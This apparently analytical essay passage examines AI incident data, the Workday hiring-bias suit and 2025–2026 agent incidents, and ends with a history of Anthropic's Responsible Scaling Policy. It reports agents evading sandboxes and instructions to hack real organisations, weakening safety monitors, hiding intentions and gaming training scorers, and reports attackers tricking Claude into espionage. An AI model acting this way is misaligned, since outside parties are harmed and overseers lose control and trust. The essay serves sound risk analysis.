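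The OECD's own study of the monitor, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), groups the reports into 14 themes and finds three patterns of coverage: increasing, intermittent and declining. The patterns reflect each theme's share of coverage, so a "declining" theme could still be getting more reports each year. Likewise, the OECD notes that AI incidents as a whole seem to attract more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

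### One batch, sorted by hand

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten groups by theme. The first two columns below come from that roundup. The other four are based on comparing each incident's title with the definitions of bias, misuse and loss of control, and another reader would probably classify some incidents differently.

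| Grouping | Incidents | Bias | Misuse | Loss of control | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Errors in legal, official and news records | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
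| Privacy, identity and fakes without a fraud motive | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **148** | **5** | **79** | **3** | **61** |

Misuse makes up 53% of the reported incidents in the batch, bias 3% and loss of control 2%. The remaining 41% fit none of these three stages, so a budget that covers only those stages would leave them out. They are mostly plain failures, such as lawyers filing briefs with invented citations, delivery robots crashing into bus shelters in Chicago, and chatbots allegedly reinforcing users' delusions.

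All three kinds of risk appear in the same three months of entries, which is what overlap predicts. Three of the five bias cases happened in 2026, well after deepfake fraud had become routine. In the clearest of them, Meta's AI-assisted layoffs allegedly fell disproportionately on employees who were on protected leave. In another, Eightfold AI allegedly scored job applicants in secret. In the third, failures in a face-checking system in South Africa reportedly disrupted access to social grants. The two older cases are wrongful arrests in Maryland and Florida after police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Only the Meta title alleges that a system treated one group worse than another. The other four describe unfair treatment of individuals, and testing would be needed to find out whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups.

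The three loss-of-control cases are the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email and two incidents in which AI models under evaluation acted on outside systems. This count is probably too low for the period. Atherton mentions several notable agent incidents from late July that missed the batch's cutoff, and the AI Incident Database (2026) described "a pronounced cluster" of agent incidents in the previous batch.

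Some incidents resist sorting:

- In April 2026 Waymo's driverless cars reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones, which the company can't have wanted. Whether this is loss of control depends on how readily Waymo could have stopped them. Counting all 18 physical incidents would raise the loss-of-control total from 3 to 21, but some clearly don't belong there. A US Navy drone vessel, for example, capsized a support boat after it received a command that someone had sent by accident.
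- Someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. For the attacker this was misuse. For whoever ran the bot, it was a system acting against their intentions.
- Four of the chatbot cases count as misuse because the user allegedly consulted ChatGPT about an attack or about disposing of bodies. Where a chatbot allegedly fed somebody's delusions before a killing, nobody had set out to use it for harm.
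- Plaintiffs allege that landlords and petrol stations used software to push up rents and pump prices. These two cases are in the last column as ordinary business software, but since the alleged aim was to make customers pay more, misuse would be a defensible label too.

Reclassifying these cases would greatly change the two smaller totals but barely affect the total for misuse, which would remain the largest of the three under any reasonable sorting.

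The editors' choices matter more. After reports of fake media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press for incidents that the international news had missed. Fifteen incidents in the batch concern Kosovo, all of them misuse, and without them the share of misuse drops from 53% to 48%. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, and gives the driverless-car incidents and older chatbot cases as further examples.

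Incidents also take time to enter the database. Of the 148 incidents, 53 are dated before 2026, 41 of them in 2025, so the 2025 total was still growing in the summer of 2026. The delay can be especially long for bias. The Maryland arrest happened in June 2021 and the Florida one in August 2024, yet both entered the database in mid-2026. Two cases are too few to establish that bias takes longer to surface than fraud, but if it does, bias will always seem to be declining in the most recent year.

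For the same reason, the growth of the batches doesn't measure growth in harm. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 108 new incidents for the three months to January 2026. The May to July batch is 37% larger, but some of the difference comes from the editors working through older reports.

### Who reports, and what goes unreported

Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, that not all of those reach the database, and that some of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones.

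Voluntary reporting almost certainly misses a larger fraction of some risks than others, which distorts comparisons between them. Fraud victims usually find out and have a story for the local newspaper, while rejected job applicants seldom know what happened. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, but there has been little litigation over them. Experts say this is partly because applicants don't know that an employer used AI and because it is difficult to sue over new technology. Simon Mylius, who leads work on the MIT tracker, makes a similar point to Booth about erosion of rights and loss of privacy, which are hard to see in any single incident but add up.

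Counting incidents also ignores their size. Eightfold's alleged secret scoring of job applicants is one entry, and so is the case of a woman in Guelph, Ontario, who lost $14,000 to a fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast. If bias tends to come from a few widely used systems and fraud from many separate crimes, incident counts will understate bias relative to fraud, regardless of how incidents are reported.

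### The earliest cases

Early incidents can test staggered onset, the claim that AI risks begin at different times. A well-documented case of bias dates from the 1980s, when St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that marked down women and people with non-European names. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated. A good candidate for an early case of misuse dates from late 2017, when people began posting pornography in which AI had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. For loss of control in the wide sense, a good candidate dates from July 2025, when a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing.

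That order fits the staged framing, but it depends on what counts as AI. The St George's program followed rules that a person had written to imitate the school's selectors. If it counts, so presumably does Knight Capital's trading software, which sent out millions of unintended orders in August 2012 and ran for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Loss of control then comes five years before the celebrity fakes. If only software that learns from data counts, both cases are excluded and the original order returns, because Amazon had found by 2015, before the fakes, that an experimental recruiting tool trained on past applications was marking down women.

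So the staged order of first incidents holds for machine learning and fails for automation more broadly. The gaps are also uneven: roughly two years between the learning-system cases of bias and misuse, and eight more before loss of control. An older case could turn up for any of them. (The batch itself is no help here. Its oldest misuse case, a deepfake investment scam, has the date 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder, and the oldest bias case is the 2021 arrest. On those entries alone misuse came first.)

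Incident records are weak evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe. If a disaster had a 1% chance of occurring each year, ten years of perfect records would contain no instance of it about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). The empty record would look the same if the yearly chance were zero. This matters most for biological weapons and for loss of control in the narrow sense, where the concern is unprecedented events. The three loss-of-control incidents in the batch are evidence that small failures occur, but they are little help in estimating the chance of a large one.

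### Mobley v. Workday

Following a single case over several years gives some idea of whether anyone has dealt with bias, which counting incidents can't settle. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and got none of them. Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours.

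The plaintiffs say that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this and says its technology uses only job qualifications. But software can disadvantage a group without data on who belongs to it. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could indicate his race. They also claim that the software picks up "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history.

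Judge Rita Lin has rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but she has let the plaintiffs proceed on disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes a Trump administration executive order that directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, which leaves more of that enforcement to private suits like this one.

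In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective claim of age discrimination. KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* says it was open to people who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 at the time. More than 15,000 joined. Early in 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. In June she ruled that Workday must face claims under California law and most of the other recent additions to the suit, but she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let the company appeal the age ruling immediately.

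In September the plaintiffs asked to turn the suit into a class action, and Workday filed its reply on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that it is only a vendor whose customers make the decisions. Each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. The company also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

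Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications, so the company is right that a rejection by itself is weak evidence of bias. It is less persuasive when it argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. People join a suit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A comparison of rejection rates by age, with the features on and off, would help. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the parties obtained for the case does not include it.

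No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminated against Mobley. His lawsuit is still pending, but that doesn't prove that hiring software discriminates in 2026, because a lawsuit can outlast the harm it concerns. The dispute does cover six years of applications, though, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If bias were an early stage of AI risk that had ended, somebody ought to be able to show that these tools now treat applicants fairly, but so far neither side can produce the age figures for this case, which is the best known. Lin will hear arguments about the class and the age collective on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

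## AI agents as attackers' tools and as systems that exceed their instructions

AI agents account for only a small part of the incident record, but they are the best reason to expect misuse and loss of control to overlap. To finish a long task alone, an agent has to split the goal into steps, use software tools, keep track of its progress and try another way when a step fails. Breaking into a company's network is such a task, so an agent with these abilities is useful to attackers. But an agent that tries another way whenever it is blocked may also try to get around a rule that blocks it. The same ability would then help criminals and let systems exceed their instructions, and both risks would grow as agents learned to handle longer tasks.

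OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers a break-in by the company's own agents, warns that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents. It also says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

The shared-capability argument predicts that misuse and loss of control become possible at about the same time. Whether they occur at the same time also depends on conditions other than capability. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and can get access to the model, while loss of control requires a model that tends to exceed its instructions and a setting that allows it to.

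### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It made the case public in November.

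Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved a few steps, such as the first break-in and the removal of any data from the victim's network. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences.

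Claude often overstated what it had found during the attacks and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside experts doubted the report. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. The report named no victims and listed none of the technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks. It also didn't explain how Anthropic had measured the AI's share of the work. In the example above, the AI's share would be 86 to 99% if measured by time, so the published figure must use another measure.

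These doubts are reasonable, but they apply mainly to how new and how automated the campaign was. The shared-capability argument depends only on an agent being able to do hours of intrusion work between human decisions.

Later evidence makes that claim more plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, finds that the 2025 way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One case is an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took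 more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

AI agents ran much of this operation, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. When a security product recognised the group's malicious software, the agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies down by forcing them to build new tools, but with agents, rebuilding them took the group little effort.

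This time the report listed technical traces, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so outsiders can check more than they could in 2025. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the exercises, the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store, which gradually became a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. On 4 July heavy use by the agents put the store out of service. OpenAI's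 engineers rebuilt it and closed the security holes they knew about. On 8 July, the day the rebuilt store was ready, agents restored both the message board and their internet access.

By then the agents were taking a test of their ability to break into software. Some looked for the answers on other companies' systems, and between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took login credentials and some private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

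Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, 68 days after the first note, and the company made the connection the next day. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant that was.

This account has had more outside checking than the 2025 espionage report. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

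OpenAI then began to publish smaller cases, and by 16 October 2026 its disclosure page listed 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after questioning in its written reasoning whether it had permission.

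Forlini dates the earliest case to January 2026. But *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), which cover the first six disclosures, both mention a case from October 2025. A model had uploaded a file to a public website so that it could cite the file as a source.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of possible misbehaviour by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that the company also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so the total is not a count of victims. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had found nothing else as large or as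 severe as the Hugging Face breach.

In one of the more serious cases, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. The Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. The only confirmed unauthorised access was to the portal. According to the magazine Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

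OpenAI chose to publish the 19 cases under a voluntary scheme, and outsiders have found others. The research lab Transluce discovered that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Transluce also found similar activity on other government sites, but could not clearly trace some of it to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

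### Anthropic's incidents

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up had left it connected.

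In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fortune (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it. Claude then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. None of the organisations affected by the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

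Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases that Anthropic judged significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins, with "minimal real-world impact". Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a fee or an access token to reach data, and evaded the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local governments.

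In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October.

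| Incident | When | Known harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Unauthorised access | Anthropic found it about seven months later |
| OpenAI agent bypasses limits on the Medicare statistics portal | June 2026 | Unauthorised access to the portal | Authorities heard about three months later |
| OpenAI model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | An unauthorised payment | OpenAI found it in September |
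| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Some private data and credentials taken | OpenAI connected it to its agents about ten days after the break-in began |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | A false record, marked as spam | Police heard after 81 days |

The largest breach in the table came to light fastest, partly because the victim noticed it. The less conspicuous cases went undiscovered or unreported for months. If that pattern is general, the known incidents overrepresent the conspicuous ones, and some from late 2026 are not yet public.

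### A gap of months

The length of the gap between misuse and loss of control depends on which cases one compares. The table below shows the two timelines side by side. Its first row uses two older cases. In June 2025, Anthropic identified a series of intrusions in which people still directed the AI closely, and the following month Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database.

| What to compare | Misuse | Loss of control, in the wide sense | Gap |
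|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is involved in a damaging incident | June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month |
| An agent does most of the work of breaking into an outside organisation | September 2025 | January 2026 | 4 months |
| The public learns of such a break-in | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| An intrusion uses many agents at once | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 months |

The second row is the fairest comparison because both sides involve the same kind of harm. Four months is a very short stage. Someone who read about the espionage campaign in November 2025 and only then began preparing for agents that break into systems without being told to would have had about two months before the first known case.

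Another discovery could also shrink the gap further or reverse the order. The gap was seven months until August 2026, when Anthropic found the January incident. Before that, the earliest known break-in of this kind dated from April, as Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos noted. The September 2025 date for misuse is when Anthropic detected the campaign, which had begun earlier.

The two kinds of case also look alike in detail, as expected under the shared-capability argument. In both, Claude worked for hours without human help, searched for weaknesses and used credentials that did not belong to it. The test runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Some of this resemblance arises because the developers had asked the models to hack something in the tests. The Medicare portal and the hospital bed data are better evidence that agents also use these abilities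 on tasks that don't involve hacking, because those agents were doing ordinary research.

Claude was also acting on false information in both kinds of case. The spies claimed to be testing defences, and Claude read in the test instructions that it was offline. A model that was better at checking whether its target was real and whether it had permission to attack would be harder to misuse and less likely to overstep. Better checking therefore seems to defend against both risks, and a planner who budgets for them separately would undervalue it.

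For a single model, loss of control may come before misuse. Criminals usually can't use a model until its release, but the company's own staff run it for months before that, often with its safeguards switched off for testing. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal use only. Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems during a pre-release test, yet Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on any Mythos-class model up to August 2026. Stronger safeguards on those models explain part of the difference. Even so, Anthropic's most capable models reversed the staged order, in which misuse comes first.

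### Bad containment or bad behaviour

Many security specialists see these incidents as ordinary security failures. McKerchar said the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and argued that the basic practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Fried and Sabin report that many other experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. According to a LinkedIn post quoted in The National (2026), talk of "rogue" models distracts from what OpenAI itself did.

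The companies accept much of this. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, blamed both gaps in the company's practices and the fact that its models had improved faster than it expected.

Others emphasize the model's role. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, pointed out that nobody with bad intentions was using OpenAI's agents at the time. "The AI itself was the attacker," he wrote in a post that Common Dreams quotes. The OECD's incident monitor takes a middle position in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which attributes the cyberattack to a malfunction of the AI system.

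Anthropic's alignment assessment of 9 September suggests that poor containment doesn't fully explain the incidents, because different models behaved differently when given the same opportunity. In one of Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also re-ran the original incidents from various points with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

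When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so how they would behave on real systems is uncertain. But the experiments do show that the outcome depended on the model as well as on the open connection.

They also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and named two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

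OpenAI's agents also differed from an ordinary software bug, which usually stays fixed once engineers close the hole. The agents had found new routes to the internet by the day the repair was complete. The engineers were repairing an outage and did not realise that the agents were communicating, so the episode does not show that the agents could defeat a determined effort to contain them.

The companies are still to blame, since a firm remains responsible for a dangerous system after losing control of it. The security specialists' point is also useful in practice, because better isolation would have prevented most of these break-ins regardless of how the models tended to behave, and engineers already know how to build it.

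### Persistence as an explanation

More specifically, both companies say the agents tried too hard. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI's data support a similar explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident.

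Training may have encouraged this. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks the programs that score OpenAI's models in training missed some cheating and so rewarded it, making further cheating more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach.

In October OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but ABC News reported that the company had no satisfying explanation.

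Critics answer that over-persistence is itself the problem. In a thezvi post about one of OpenAI's disclosures, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a model shows "the most classic alignment failure of all" when it gets around its instructions and restrictions to complete its task and the user obviously would not want that. The wide definition of loss of control supports his view, since a system can act against its developers' intentions without malice.

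Persistence also explains some incidents better than others. In Anthropic's four break-ins, each model kept to the exercise it had been given, worked alone and did not try to hide what it had done. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group. Persistence also doesn't easily explain the concealment in a separate case, where a model in training left notes for its later self, one of which said to be transparent "only if asked" (as Forlini reports).

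The sceptics have a better argument on the other half of the definition, that people cannot readily stop or correct the system. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, the same day as its alarm. An internal Claude model stopped its own attack when it concluded that the target was real, though Anthropic called this a possibly lucky outcome because the model carried on in most of the re-runs. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, nobody tried to stop the agent because nobody had noticed it.

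If the definition of loss of control requires people to try to stop a system and fail, few of these incidents meet it. The incident with Summer Yue's inbox does, and the agents' return after the July repair comes close. If the definition also covers systems that misbehave for weeks without anyone noticing, the Hugging Face breach and most of the break-ins qualify. The broader reading seems right, because people can't stop a system if they don't know it is misbehaving. But it makes loss of control depend on how closely a company watches its systems, and it includes trivial cases. The false murder tip is an especially weak case, since Anthropic had set the model to invent tasks on random webpages and carry them out.

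### The four tests applied to agents

No AI agent has caused a catastrophe, whether acting on its own or used by an attacker. The known damage consists of stolen data, exposed credentials, deleted records, a false police tip and a lot of cleanup work.

Anthropic's blackmail experiments had already met the test for a laboratory precursor of loss of control. Anthropic has since studied cases in which agents altered records and hid changes to code, and it reports substantial progress in reducing the misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

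In the wide sense, this risk had also met the test of a first real incident by January 2026 at the latest, if the incident has to involve harm to an outside organisation. It has not met that test in the narrow sense, because even after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI regained control of its agents within days of discovering what they were doing.

Loss of control does not yet routinely cause harm. No national statistics record it, and serious cases are rare relative to how often companies run these systems. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of about 141,000 runs, and its later scan of some 481 million transcripts found nothing as severe beyond the four known incidents. The notices to more than 100 organisations show that the misbehaviour was widespread, but not how many of those organisations were harmed. Attacks that agents carry out for criminals and spies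 are well documented, but no count of them is comparable to the FBI's fraud figures.

The remaining test, a failure to rule out catastrophe, is the hardest to judge. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, and it considers designing tests that predict real behaviour an unsolved research problem. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Neither company concludes in its account of these incidents that its models could cause a catastrophic loss of control. But if the checks missed this behaviour, a reassuring result from the same checks is now weaker evidence that a model is safe.

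## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from levels to separate thresholds

In September 2023, two months after Amodei gave the Senate his timetable, Anthropic adopted a safety plan that set no dates for the risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy consists of if-then commitments, promises to add a safeguard when a stated capability appears. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times and published its reasons, so the revisions show how a staged plan fared as the capabilities arrived.

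The policy covers only catastrophes. In version 1.0, Anthropic had in mind events that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic left bias to its other work, so the policy's history is evidence about the order of misuse and loss of control but not about the first stage.

### Levels of severity

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for Claude 2 and, probably, the other leading models of 2023. These models might give out information about weapons, but too unreliably to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomy. It would meet the autonomy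 condition if it scored 50% on a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

The levels therefore ranked risks by severity, and either misuse or loss of control could trigger the same level. The scheme did not assume that misuse would come first. However, it required each level's defences as a set, so a model that reached ASL-3 through autonomy alone would also have needed all of that level's defences against misuse.

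When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that ASL-4 and above were too far from existing systems to define. Unlike the pathogens handled at the highest biosafety levels, ASL-4 systems did not yet exist. The company promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, and to pause scaling up its models whenever its safeguards fell behind.

### The levels come apart

In October 2024, after 13 months, Anthropic turned the autonomy trigger into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more testing, and the company would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but ASL-3 would not follow automatically. Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threat was, and that it now believed autonomy at that level did not need ASL-3 protection. Under the policy's test, this revision moved the onset of a loss-of-control risk later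 without any change in the models.

The same revision added a threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two, and did the same with the threshold for weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also gave each threshold its own safeguards. For example, a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company would need ASL-3 security against theft and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It would not automatically need the ASL-3 measures against misuse by the public.

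Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Later events supported this. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 weapons safeguards in May 2025, but nine months later it still judged that its best model could not replace an entry-level researcher, so a single scale would have had to place that model at two levels at once.

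The weapons safeguards took effect under another rule from the March version. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main weapons danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft by an employee. For automated research, the company was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft. The reasoning seems sound, and it is another example of two risks at the same "level" needing different defences. But Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month it took effect, which invites suspicion.

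The safeguards also had a gap. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and it led the company to revise its February rating of the risk, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The date a company activates a safeguard is therefore only an approximate date for when the protection begins.

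### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for automated research. To avoid relying only on its own judgement, the company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole Responsible Scaling Policy.

Version 3.0 no longer lists the controls that future models will need. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for safeguards it already has. Anthropic explained that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and that governments had moved slowly while the political climate shifted towards competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the planned higher-level safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not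 possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and "not hard commitments".

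Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December. It sets four separate thresholds. The last column of the table draws on Anthropic's model documentation, its August risk report and a November filing with the US financial regulator.

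| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Anthropic treats its strongest models as having this ability |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Anthropic judges that its models fall short, with some uncertainty |
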